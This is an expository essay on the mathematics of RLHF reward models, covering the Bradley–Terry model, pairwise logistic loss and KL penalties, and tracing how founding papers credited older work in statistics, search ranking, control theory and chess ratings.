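# Older techniques rediscovered in language-model reward modeling

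## How language models are trained from human comparisons

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next "token" (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. At that stage it can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with only this first training, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The Allen Institute for AI trained the same Llama model further to make Tülu 3 405B, whose output for the same prompt named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

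Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one method developers use in that further training. People compare responses from the language model, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons so that it gives any response a single score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, and OpenAI used nearly the same methods for the first ChatGPT. Developers now combine RLHF with other stages, chiefly imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, as Lambert describes. RLHF is still in use. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) lists reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals".

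The mathematics of RLHF consists of a few formulas, each used earlier in statistics, web search, control theory or chess.

### One prompt, two responses

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one example, a twenty-year-old man writes that he has his first date tomorrow. He and the girl will cycle to the beach, he is nervous, and he would like some tips. His post is the prompt, written $x$. One model's summary says that he has a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and wants to know what to bring and what to do. Another model's summary adds that this is his first date ever, that they are cycling there and that he is nervous.

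Suppose a labeler, someone paid to make such judgments, prefers the fuller summary. The preferred summary is written $y_w$, for winner, and the other $y_l$, for loser. The triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ is one training example, and Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 of them. Ranking several responses at once is quicker than comparing them pair by pair. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses yielded 36 comparisons.

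In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried asking people for numerical scores, similar to a mark out of ten, instead of comparisons. People had trouble giving consistent, fine-grained scores, and comparisons were almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks.

Comparisons are noisy. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In the summarization project, the researchers who had written the criteria agreed with each other 73% of the time. A dataset like this contains many contradictions, so no scoring rule can get every pair right. Fitting it requires a model in which the better response usually wins, and which specifies how often.

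### From choices to scores

The logistic function supplies that account. It turns any number into a probability:

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function gives 50% at $z=0$, 73% at $z=1$, and the remaining 27% at $z=-1$. As $z$ grows, the probability approaches 100% but never reaches it.

The Bradley–Terry model applies this function to the difference between two scores. If items $i$ and $j$ have scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, then

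$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}=\sigma(s_i-s_j).$$

An item that scores one point more than its rival wins 73% of the time, or at odds of about 2.7 to 1. The odds are the same whether the scores are 3 and 2 or 103 and 102. The items can be chess players, brands of coffee or summaries of a Reddit post.

In practice nobody knows the scores, and one has to work back to them from the results. The usual way is maximum likelihood: choose the scores under which the observed results would have been most probable. Say that A has beaten B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and let $d$ be the unknown gap between their scores. The log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of those results, is

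$$73\log\sigma(d)+27\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

With natural logarithms, a gap of 0 gives a log-likelihood of −69.3 and a gap of 2 gives −66.7. The best value is −58.3, at a gap of 0.99, where the predicted rate of winning equals the observed 73%. If A had won all 100 times, no finite gap would have been best, because a larger one would always have fitted a little better. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, notes that an undefeated player in a tournament likewise has an infinite estimated strength.

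A chess player builds up a record against many opponents, but a particular summary of a post may be compared with another summary only once. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response reliably. Partly for this reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats ranking whole chatbots as a natural use of the Bradley–Terry model and scoring single responses as a less straightforward one.

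The way out is to compute the score from the text. Developers take a copy of the language model, remove the part that predicts the next token and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. That is the reward model, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the following quantity small, on average over the dataset:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

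This is the pairwise logistic loss. It is the negative log-likelihood of one human choice under the Bradley–Terry model, so minimizing its average is again maximum likelihood estimation.

| Lead of one response over the other | Predicted chance that it wins | Loss if the labeler picks it | Loss if the labeler picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
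| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Confident mistakes add a lot to the loss and produce the largest corrections. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* shows that the push on each score equals the observed result minus the predicted probability. If the beach summary with the extra details leads by one point and the labeler picks it, the push is 0.27. If the labeler picks the other summary, the push is 0.73 in the opposite direction.

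To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Labelers agree with each other at nearly the same rate, so there was probably little more to learn from choices of this kind.

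The zero point of the scores is a convention, because labelers only compare responses to the same prompt, such as two summaries of one post. Adding five points to the score of every response to the beach post, and nothing to the scores for any other post, would fit the data equally well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such a shift changes neither the predicted choices nor the language model that the next stage of training aims to produce. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

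### From scores to a trained policy

The next stage uses the reward model to improve the language model. In reinforcement learning, the language model is called a policy, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, which is the probability of producing response $y$ to prompt $x$. The policy repeatedly generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm (in these early papers, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. This stage needs no human judgments beyond those already used to train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 unlabeled prompts.

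The loop goes wrong if nothing constrains it. The reward model is an approximation fitted to the kind of text the starting model tends to write, and its scores for very different text may mean little. A policy trained to score well can end up producing such text. Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for continuing stories in a positive tone, and observed that optimizing this reward without constraint would lead to incoherent text. They therefore penalized the policy for moving away from the starting model, a remedy they credited to earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

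The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference, averaged over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the policy and the reference generally changes the result, because the average is then over responses drawn from the reference.

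A coin makes the size of the thing clear. Let the reference be a fair coin and let the policy be a coin that lands tails 73% of the time. The divergence is $0.73\log(0.73/0.5)+0.27\log(0.27/0.5)$, or about 0.11. For a coin that always lands tails it is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, uses such a coin to show what happens when a controller pays both for bad outcomes and for interference. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and biasing the coin costs its KL divergence from a fair one. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.50 on average. Forcing tails every time costs 0.69, all of it for the interference. The cheapest choice is to let heads come up 27% of the time, for a total of 0.38. (That 27% is the logistic function at −1 again, and no accident, because the best trade-off under a KL charge weights each outcome by an exponential of its score.)

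RLHF sets the same kind of trade-off, with a reward in place of a cost. The full objective is to find the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the collection of prompts: expected reward, minus β times the KL divergence. The number β sets the price of drift. Suppose the nervous-cyclist summary has a reward of 2 and training has made it four times as probable as it was under the reference model. The logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. With β at 0.1 the summary still counts for 1.86 after the penalty, and there is every reason to push further. With β at 1 it counts for only 0.61, and a plainer summary whose probability has not moved would beat it with a reward of 1.

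Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. Training that only maximized reward would do nothing to preserve variety.

Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with the whole procedure, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

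Two methods related to this pipeline use the same formulas. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, using β times the log ratio of policy to reference in place of the reward model's score. Leaderboards in the style of *Chatbot Arena* (2024) rank finished systems by collecting votes between pairs of anonymous answers and fitting one Bradley–Terry score to each system.

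### Four older literatures

Statisticians and psychologists have studied paired comparisons since the 1920s to measure things that people can compare more easily than they can quantify. The central equation of reward modeling is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had already published it in German in 1929 as a way to score tournaments, and Newman calls the 1952 paper a rediscovery.

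Learning to rank is the branch of information retrieval that trains a scoring function to order documents for a search query. The training data are either explicit judgments of relevance or records of which results people clicked. Training a reward model is nearly the same problem, with a prompt in place of the query and responses in place of the documents. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their approach to reward modeling came from this field.

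In stochastic control, the study of how to steer systems subject to chance, Todorov worked with an agent that receives a KL penalty for departing from "passive dynamics", meaning what the system would do if left alone. Neuroscientists later adopted the idea. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses an objective of reward minus a constant times the KL divergence from a default policy. This is the RLHF objective for a single decision, apart from the name of the constant. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe the optimization side of RLHF as borrowed from control theory in general.

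Arpad Elo's rating system, best known from chess, raises or lowers a player's rating after each game in proportion to the difference between the actual result and the one the ratings predicted. Reward models are trained with the same "observed minus predicted" correction.

Similar formulas do not show how researchers in one field came to use an idea from another. Language-model researchers may have inherited some of these methods and credited the source. They may have derived others independently, unaware of the published solutions, or credited the older work at first and then stopped as later papers cited only one another. It is also unclear whether this history made a practical difference. A loss function works equally well whoever devised it, but the older fields had also published on how to handle ties, careless judges and circular preferences, all of which language-model researchers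 would encounter.

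## What counts as a rediscovery, and what the founding papers cited

Calling a technique a rediscovery suggests that someone found it again without knowing it existed. This is one of four ways a formula in reward modeling may be related to an older one, and the hardest to establish.

A technique is *inherited and credited* if researchers took it from an earlier source and name that source where they use it. Readers can check for the credit in the sentence that introduces the formula. A matching entry in the reference list is weak evidence by itself, because a paper may cite the same work for an unrelated reason.

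A technique is *inherited with a dropped citation* if it came from the older source but the latest paper no longer mentions that source. The test is to follow the credits backward. If paper C credits paper B for the method, and B credits paper A, then the method in C came from A, even if C never mentions A.

A technique is *derived again independently* if researchers reached it without help from the older work. Establishing this requires that no chain of citations leads back to the older work, and also some positive evidence, such as researchers deriving the formula from scratch and presenting it as new, or later writing that they had not known of the earlier version. A missing citation is not enough, because researchers may have used the older work without citing it. Bradley and Terry's rediscovery of Zermelo's model is one example of independent derivation.

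The last relation, *the same formula applied to a different problem*, concerns an idea's content rather than how it spread, so it can hold together with any of the others. One can test for it by writing both versions in the same notation and comparing the data and the unknowns. Chess ratings and reward models share a formula, but chess has far more comparisons per player than reward modeling has per response, and this changes what the old results imply. For example, an undefeated player's estimated strength is infinite, but this problem is rare in chess. If labelers see each response only once, every preferred response is undefeated, and separate scores for the responses would all diverge to infinity. Reward models largely avoid this by computing scores from the text.

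Independent derivation is common. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently, and that those made only once need a special explanation. On this view, several people will make a discovery once the problem and the tools are available. The Bradley–Terry model fits this pattern well, because anyone who wants to estimate strengths from wins and losses, and assumes that the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two strengths, can derive it in a line or two of algebra.

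Merton also described "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so widely known that people use it without citing its source, and eventually without knowing what it was. One example is the KL divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. The papers that established RLHF for language models all use it, as does the DPO paper, and none of them cites the 1951 article. Nobody would call that a lapse, because curious readers can still find the original from the name, and every textbook on information theory explains the idea. A missing citation matters more when the older literature contains results that newer researchers lack and would have no other reason to look for.

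Names are an unreliable guide to origins. Stephen Stigler, a historian of statistics, proposed in 1980 that "no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer", and he deliberately credited the law to Merton to make it an example of itself. The Bradley–Terry model is another example, because Zermelo proposed it first. Researchers who cite Bradley and Terry therefore credit the right tradition but not its originator.

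### Whom each team credited

Both of the central formulas of RLHF appeared in deep-learning papers in 2017, with citations to their earlier sources. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between pairs of one- or two-second video clips. They summed the predicted reward over each clip and put the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula. Just below the formula, they cited Bradley and Terry, the choice rule of the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, and Arpad Elo's 1978 book on chess ratings. By their own account, they followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014) and gathered feedback much as Aaron Wilson and colleagues (2012) had. They described their contribution as scaling the approach up to deep reinforcement learning.

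In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to compose melodies and design drug-like molecules, with a penalty for departing from a network that had learned from real examples. They called this method KL control, described it as a branch of stochastic optimal control, and cited papers by Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik. Their objective was the expected reward divided by a constant $c$, minus the KL divergence. Multiplying this by $c$ gives the RLHF objective, with $c$ in place of β.

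Ziegler and colleagues combined the two ideas in 2019 and applied them to a language model. OpenAI used the combination for summarization in 2020 and for InstructGPT in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, also used it in 2022, building on a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and others at the company. DPO followed in 2023.

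In 2005, Christopher Burges and colleagues published RankNet, a neural network for ordering search results that they trained with a pairwise logistic loss. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to whole rankings, is named partly after Robin Plackett, for his 1975 paper on rankings.

| Paper | Sources named for the loss on human choices | Sources named for the KL penalty | Older sources missing from the whole reference list |
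|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Bradley and Terry, Luce, Shepard, Elo | No such penalty | Learning to rank |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | None for the formula; Christiano and colleagues for asking people to choose | Jaques and colleagues, 2017 and 2019 | Bradley and Terry, Luce, Elo, learning to rank, Todorov, Kappen |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Five works on learning to rank | Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Bradley and Terry, Luce, Elo, RankNet, Todorov, Kappen |
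| InstructGPT, 2022 | Stiennon and colleagues | None in the sentence that introduces it; Stiennon and colleagues for the whole stage | Bradley and Terry, Luce, Elo, learning to rank, Todorov, Kappen |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Askell and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Bradley and Terry, Luce, Elo, learning to rank, Todorov, Kappen, Jaques, Christiano and colleagues (2017) |
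| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Bradley and Terry, Plackett, Luce | Jaques and colleagues, 2017 and 2020 | Elo, RankNet, Todorov, Kappen |

### How the credits went missing

The statistical credit disappeared first. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four continuations of a text at a time and asked for the best one. Their loss uses the logarithm of

$$P(\text{labeler picks } y_b)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

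The formula in Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper is Luce's choice rule, which with two options is the Bradley–Terry model. Under this rule, a response that scores one point higher than each of its rivals wins 73% of the time against one rival and 48% of the time against three equal rivals. Ziegler and colleagues gave no source for the formula, but they wrote that they followed Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper in asking people to choose. Because the 2017 paper cited Luce's rule, this is clearly a dropped citation.

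Citations of work on learning from comparisons that predated deep learning also disappeared. The 2017 paper had discussed Akrour, Wilson and a dozen others. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned "a long history of work" on learning reward models from people, but cited only its recent applications in deep learning, none older than 2017.

Stiennon and colleagues then traced the pairwise loss to a different source, "prior work on learning to rank". They cited Tie-Yan Liu's textbook on learning to rank, papers by Norbert Fuhr (1989) and by Brian Bartell and colleagues (1994) on learning from explicit relevance judgments, and two papers by Thorsten Joachims and colleagues on learning from clicks. They did not single out RankNet, the closest match. They also cited the 2017 paper, but as an example of training agents in simulated environments, not as a source for the loss.

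Both accounts of the loss can be right, because both fields had long used the same formula. How the two are connected is unclear. The 2017 paper cites no work on learning to rank, so it may have arrived from statistics at a loss that search engineers already used, and the overlap may have been noticed only later. This is the only link in the table where independent derivation is a real possibility, and the derivation would be independent only of RankNet, since the paper credits Bradley and Terry.

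By 2022, papers credited few sources for their reward models. The InstructGPT team cited only Stiennon and colleagues when describing its reward model, and did not mention learning to rank, which had come up only once before. Bai and colleagues cited Askell and colleagues for training what they called preference models, and Stiennon and colleagues for the reinforcement learning. A reader can trace their method back to Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper by following citations from Bai to Stiennon, then to Ziegler, then to Christiano, and finally to Bradley and Terry. Because each of these citations is in print, nothing was rediscovered. But the reader has to know what to look for, since several of those papers cite their predecessor for a general approach without giving the source of the formula.

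Elo's case is odder, because these papers use his name without citing his book. Bai and colleagues rated their models against each other with Elo scores, which they described as "essentially the chess rating system", and cited Askell and colleagues for the method. They plainly understood how the formulas are related, since they called win rates, Elo scores and preference-model scores conceptually interchangeable and gave a conversion rate of 174 Elo points to one point of reward (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10). The following year, *Safe RLHF* (2023), which introduced a method for training separate models of helpfulness and harm, also used Elo scores "as described in Askell et al.", in a sentence that closely resembles Bai and colleagues' own. This is Merton's obliteration in progress, though it did little to make the original harder to find, because "Elo" is a good search term.

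Later papers restored the statistical credit. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, a DeepMind paper from September 2022, describes its reward models as "Bradley-Terry (Elo) models", cites the 1952 paper, and adds that they have the same form as those of Ziegler and colleagues. Another laboratory had thus supplied the source that Ziegler's team left out, within three years. Rafailov and colleagues added the names and also connected them to statistical theory that was still developing. They cited Plackett for the fact that preferences determine scores only up to a constant, and a 2022 paper by Heejong Bong and Alessandro Rinaldo on when maximum likelihood estimates of such scores exist and are consistent.

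No such repair is visible for KL control. Ziegler et al. credited the penalty to both the 2017 and the 2019 papers by Jaques et al. Stiennon et al. credited only the 2019 paper, and Bai et al. credited Stiennon et al. Rafailov et al. cited the 2017 paper, *Sequence Tutor*, for the objective. For its exact solution, in which the best policy reweights the reference model by an exponential of the reward, they cited four papers, the oldest a 2007 article by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal on learning to control robots. Todorov also published on KL control in 2007, but their list includes neither that work nor Kappen's. The citation to control theory was therefore dropped too. This may be the more damaging of the two omissions, since someone who searches for "KL penalty" has no particular reason to look in the optimal control literature.

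### What a reference list leaves open

Searching these reference lists by surname gives misleading results. Christiano and colleagues cite Todorov only as first author of the paper on MuJoCo, the physics simulator in which their robots ran. Rafailov and colleagues list Burges only as an editor of the conference volume that contains someone else's article. Stiennon and colleagues cite *Sequence Tutor*, which has "KL-control" in its subtitle, as an example of reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, not as a source for their own KL penalty. Dates can mislead too. Luce published his book in 1959, but Christiano and colleagues date it 2005 and Rafailov and colleagues date it 2012, the years of reprints.

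A more serious limitation is that a reference list shows only what authors chose to cite, which may be much less than they knew. The four teams that left out Bradley and Terry between 2019 and 2022 all included people who had cited them in 2017. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2019 paper, Christiano and Amodei the summarization paper, Christiano and Jan Leike the InstructGPT paper, and Brown and Amodei the Anthropic paper. The omissions therefore cannot be explained by a whole team being unaware of the work. More likely, each team followed a habit of citing the most recent paper whose method it had used, and assumed that the earlier work was either well known or easy to find.

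The same argument applies to learning to rank, because Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe and Christiano worked on both the summarization paper, which credited the field, and the InstructGPT paper, which did not. It does not apply to control theory. *Sequence Tutor* shares no authors with the later papers in the table, and their reference lists don't show whether anyone on the later teams had read Todorov or Kappen on the subject. They may have known the work well and thought that citing Jaques and colleagues was enough, or they may have taken the penalty as a practical trick from a paper on music and molecules.

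Personal contact is even less likely to show up in citations. Bai and colleagues' paper has "reinforcement learning from human feedback" in its title but does not cite the 2017 paper that first made the approach work with deep networks. Two of the 2017 paper's six authors, Brown and Amodei, were on Bai's team at Anthropic. Bai and colleagues thank two more, Christiano and Leike, for comments on the draft.

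## The pairwise logistic loss in statistics, search ranking and reward models

When Zermelo in 1929 and Bradley and Terry in 1952 estimated strengths from paired comparisons, their data were a table of results. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times that item $i$ beat item $j$, the best scores under their model are the ones that maximize

$$\sum_{i\neq j} w_{ij}\,\log\sigma(s_i-s_j).$$

Training a reward model maximizes the same sum over pairs of responses, but the model computes each response's score from its text instead of having a separate score for each item. Statisticians, game programmers and search engineers all computed scores from features before anyone trained a reward model on text.

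### Scores computed from features

In 1973, about twenty years after Bradley and Terry's paper, Springall replaced the separate score for each item with a weighted sum of its measured features, $s_i=\theta\cdot x_i$, where $x_i$ lists the features of item $i$ and $\theta$ holds the weights. The gap between two scores is then $\theta\cdot(x_i-x_j)$, and fitting the model becomes ordinary logistic regression on differences between feature lists. Because scores depend on features, an analyst can rate a new sports team from its line-up or budget before its first match. Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-Francois Ton trace this line of work in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* and treat the reward model as its neural-network extension.

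Around 1989 Tesauro, in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, reached a similar design while working on a practical problem in backgammon. His earlier neural networks had learned from numerical scores for individual moves. Scoring every legal move, including the hopeless ones, takes an expert a lot of time, and Tesauro observed that experts do not think in absolute scores. (Ziegler and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with their labelers thirty years later.) It was easier to record the expert's chosen move and teach the network that the resulting position was better than each of the alternatives.

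A network that takes in two positions and picks the better one may change its answer when the positions swap places, or rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Tesauro prevented both problems by building the network from two mirror-image halves with shared weights. Each half reduces one position to a single number, and the output depends on the difference between the two numbers. A reward model has the same structure, with one scorer applied to both responses.

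Tesauro trained the new network on his own choices in 400 games in which he had played both sides. On the largest and hardest category of positions, it picked his preferred move 65% of the time, against 58% for an older network trained on scores. The new network had about 300 weights, and the older one had 8,000. The full system's win rate against Gammontool, a commercial program, rose from 59% to 64%. The best networks had no hidden layer, so their scores were weighted sums, as in Springall's model. Tesauro specified only "standard back-propagation", which in those years usually meant a logistic output and a squared-error loss, so he probably used the Bradley–Terry probability without the logistic loss.

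Search engines offered a much larger supply of comparisons. In 2002 Joachims showed how to infer preferences from clicks in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*. One user searched for "support vector machine" and clicked on the first, third and seventh results. Someone reading down the page would have seen and skipped the second result before clicking on the third, so Joachims inferred that the third result was better than the second, and the seventh better than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. He did not infer that any of the clicked pages was good, and data from a search engine at Carnegie Mellon University supported this caution. Users there clicked at nearly the same average position, about sixth, under three ranking methods of very different quality.

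Joachims's method, the ranking SVM (support vector machine), also works on feature differences within one query, but it uses a different loss, $\max(0,\,1-d)$, where $d$ is the preferred document's score minus the other document's. This loss is zero when the preferred document leads by at least one point, whereas the logistic loss is still 0.31 at a lead of one point. When the preferred document trails by one point, the ranking SVM's loss is 2 and the logistic loss is 1.31. Both losses favor scoring the preferred document higher, but Joachims's does not come from a probability model of the user's choice.

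Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) combined the logistic loss with a neural network in RankNet, which they presented in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*. They described each match between a query and a document by 569 numbers, many of them counts. Human judges had rated some of the documents from 1 to 5. Pairing documents that had different ratings for the same query gave 3,464,289 pairs from 11,336 queries. On a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top results, RankNet scored 0.488 on new queries, compared with 0.460 for the best of four rival systems. Ten years later, Burges wrote in Microsoft's retrospective *RankNet* that it was the first of three generations of ranking algorithms that the company put into its web search.

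RankNet, by Burges and colleagues, is a Bradley–Terry model in which a neural network computes the scores. They cited Bradley and Terry's model but considered it too restrictive, because no set of scores can make A certain to beat B. Their own formula has the same limitation, since the logistic function reaches 100% only when the gap between scores is infinite. They trained toward targets of 0 and 1 that the network could approach but never reach, and reward modelers do the same.

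By 2011 researchers were using the pairwise logistic loss to tune translation systems. These systems generated many candidate translations and chose the one with the highest weighted sum of features, but the usual method of setting the weights could not handle more than a couple of dozen features. In *Tuning as Ranking*, Hopkins and May (2011) set the weights by comparing candidates in pairs, and cited RankNet among their precedents. For the French "il ne va pas", the weights should score "he does not go" above "he goes not", and both above "she not go". For each source sentence, Hopkins and May sampled 5,000 pairs of candidates, kept the 50 with the largest differences in quality, and passed the feature differences to an off-the-shelf logistic regression program. Their method matched or nearly matched the results of established methods on three language pairs, with as many as 6,333 features.

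Hopkins and May's method for ranking translations is close to reward modeling, apart from the size of the scorer. The main difference is that they judged which candidate was better by an automatic measure of overlap with reference translations, not by human choice. Their scorer also picked the translation directly, so there was no separate policy to train.

### The loss and its gradient

The table sets RankNet beside the InstructGPT reward model.

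| | RankNet | InstructGPT reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Search query | Prompt |
| Items | Documents returned for the query | Responses to the prompt |
| Input to the scorer | 569 numerical features | The text of the prompt and response |
| Scorer | Neural network with 10 hidden units | Language model with 6 billion parameters |
| Source of the pairs | Judges' ratings of single documents | Labelers' rankings of 4 to 9 responses |
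| Loss on one pair | $\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$ | $-\log\sigma\left(r_w-r_l\right)$ |

Here $s_i$ is the score of the more relevant document, $r_w$ that of the preferred response, and $s_j$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the other item in each pair. The last row contains one function written in two ways. For any gap $z$,

$$-\log\sigma(z)=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}=\log\left(1+e^{-z}\right).$$

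In *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, Burges (2010) multiplies the difference between the two scores by an adjustable constant, which only changes the units of the scores. RankNet's loss also accepts target probabilities between 0 and 1, and the reward-model loss is the case where the target is 1.

To see how training changes the scorer, write $p=\sigma(z)$ for the predicted chance that the preferred response wins. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is

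$$\frac{dL}{dz}=-\frac{e^{-z}}{1+e^{-z}}=-(1-p).$$

Because $z=r_w-r_l$, the loss pushes the winner's score up with force $1-p$ and the loser's score down with the same force. The scores depend on the parameters $\theta$, so the chain rule gives the update

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,(1-p)\left(\nabla_\theta r_w-\nabla_\theta r_l\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of the step.

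Suppose a toy scorer for the summaries of the beach post uses two features, the number of facts a summary keeps and its length in tens of words, with weights of 0.5 and −1. The fuller summary keeps four facts in thirty words and scores $4\times0.5-3=-1$. The shorter one keeps two facts in ten words and scores $2\times0.5-1=0$. The scorer therefore gives the fuller summary a 27% chance of being picked. The labeler picks it, so the loss is 1.31 and the force is 0.73. Both features are 2 higher for the fuller summary, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each weight rises by $0.1\times0.73\times2$, or about 0.15.

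The new weights are about 0.65 and −0.85. The fuller summary now scores 0.02 and the shorter one 0.44. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.42, the predicted chance that the fuller summary is preferred has risen from 27% to 40%, and the loss has fallen to 0.92. The same arithmetic would be a RankNet update if the first feature were the number of query words in a page's title.

The losing summary's score also rose, even though the loss pushed it down, because both summaries are scored with the same weights and raising those weights to help the winner raised both scores. The loss doesn't penalize this, since it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

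### Scoring each response once

If each of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine responses is a separate training example, the reward model has to score two responses per pair, 72 in all, although there are only nine different texts. Ouyang and colleagues kept all the pairs from one prompt together as a single element of a training batch. The model scores each of the nine responses once, and the 36 losses follow from those nine numbers by subtraction. (The InstructGPT team counted one pass per pair, and so described the saving as one from 36 passes to nine.)

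Another reason to keep each prompt's pairs together was to prevent overfitting. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting the training comparisons at the expense of new ones. When a prompt has nine responses, each appears in eight pairs, so the model could update on the same text eight times, and it tended to overfit whenever it saw data more than once. Keeping the pairs together stopped the overfitting and markedly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. The team also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs. Otherwise a prompt with nine responses, which has 36 pairs, would count six times as much as a prompt with four responses, which has six.

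RankNet's developers had found the same economy. At first they updated the network after every pair of documents. Then they noticed that the gradient for a whole query can be regrouped by document:

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}}(1-p_{ij})\left(\nabla_\theta s_i-\nabla_\theta s_j\right)=\sum_i u_i\,\nabla_\theta s_i.$$

The index $i$ on the left denotes the preferred document in each pair. The term $u_i$ on the right is the net push on document $i$, which is the sum of the forces from the pairs it should win minus the sum from the pairs it should lose. Suppose A should rank above B and B above C, but their current scores are 1, 0 and 2. The force is 0.27 for A against B, 0.73 for A against C, and 0.88 for B against C. The net pushes are 1.00 on A, 0.61 on B and −1.61 on C. Net pushes always sum to zero. The network needs one backward pass per document, whereas processing each pair separately would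 require two per pair.

Burges reported that the trick cut training time from growing almost quadratically with the number of documents per query to growing almost linearly. In the retrospective, he recalled that it was discovered during work on LambdaRank, RankNet's successor. He called training speed perhaps the main technical lesson of the decade, because it allowed more experiments and larger datasets.

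He did not mention overfitting, probably because RankNet had little of it. Burges and colleagues trained for up to 100 passes through the data, and their two-layer network performed best after 22. It scored 0.500 on the training queries and 0.488 on new ones, and a version without a hidden layer scored almost the same on both. A language model with billions of parameters can memorize far more from one pass. The InstructGPT team did not need Burges's algebra, because modern software regroups the gradient automatically once the pairs share their scores, so they could easily have arrived at the trick without knowing its history.

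### The missing zero point

Burges and colleagues pointed out that adding the same amount to both scores in a pair leaves the ranking unchanged. They saw this as an advantage because a search engine never has to merge results from different queries, so the network need not learn how to. The reward-model loss has the same property, so the comparisons determine a response's score only relative to other responses to the same prompt.

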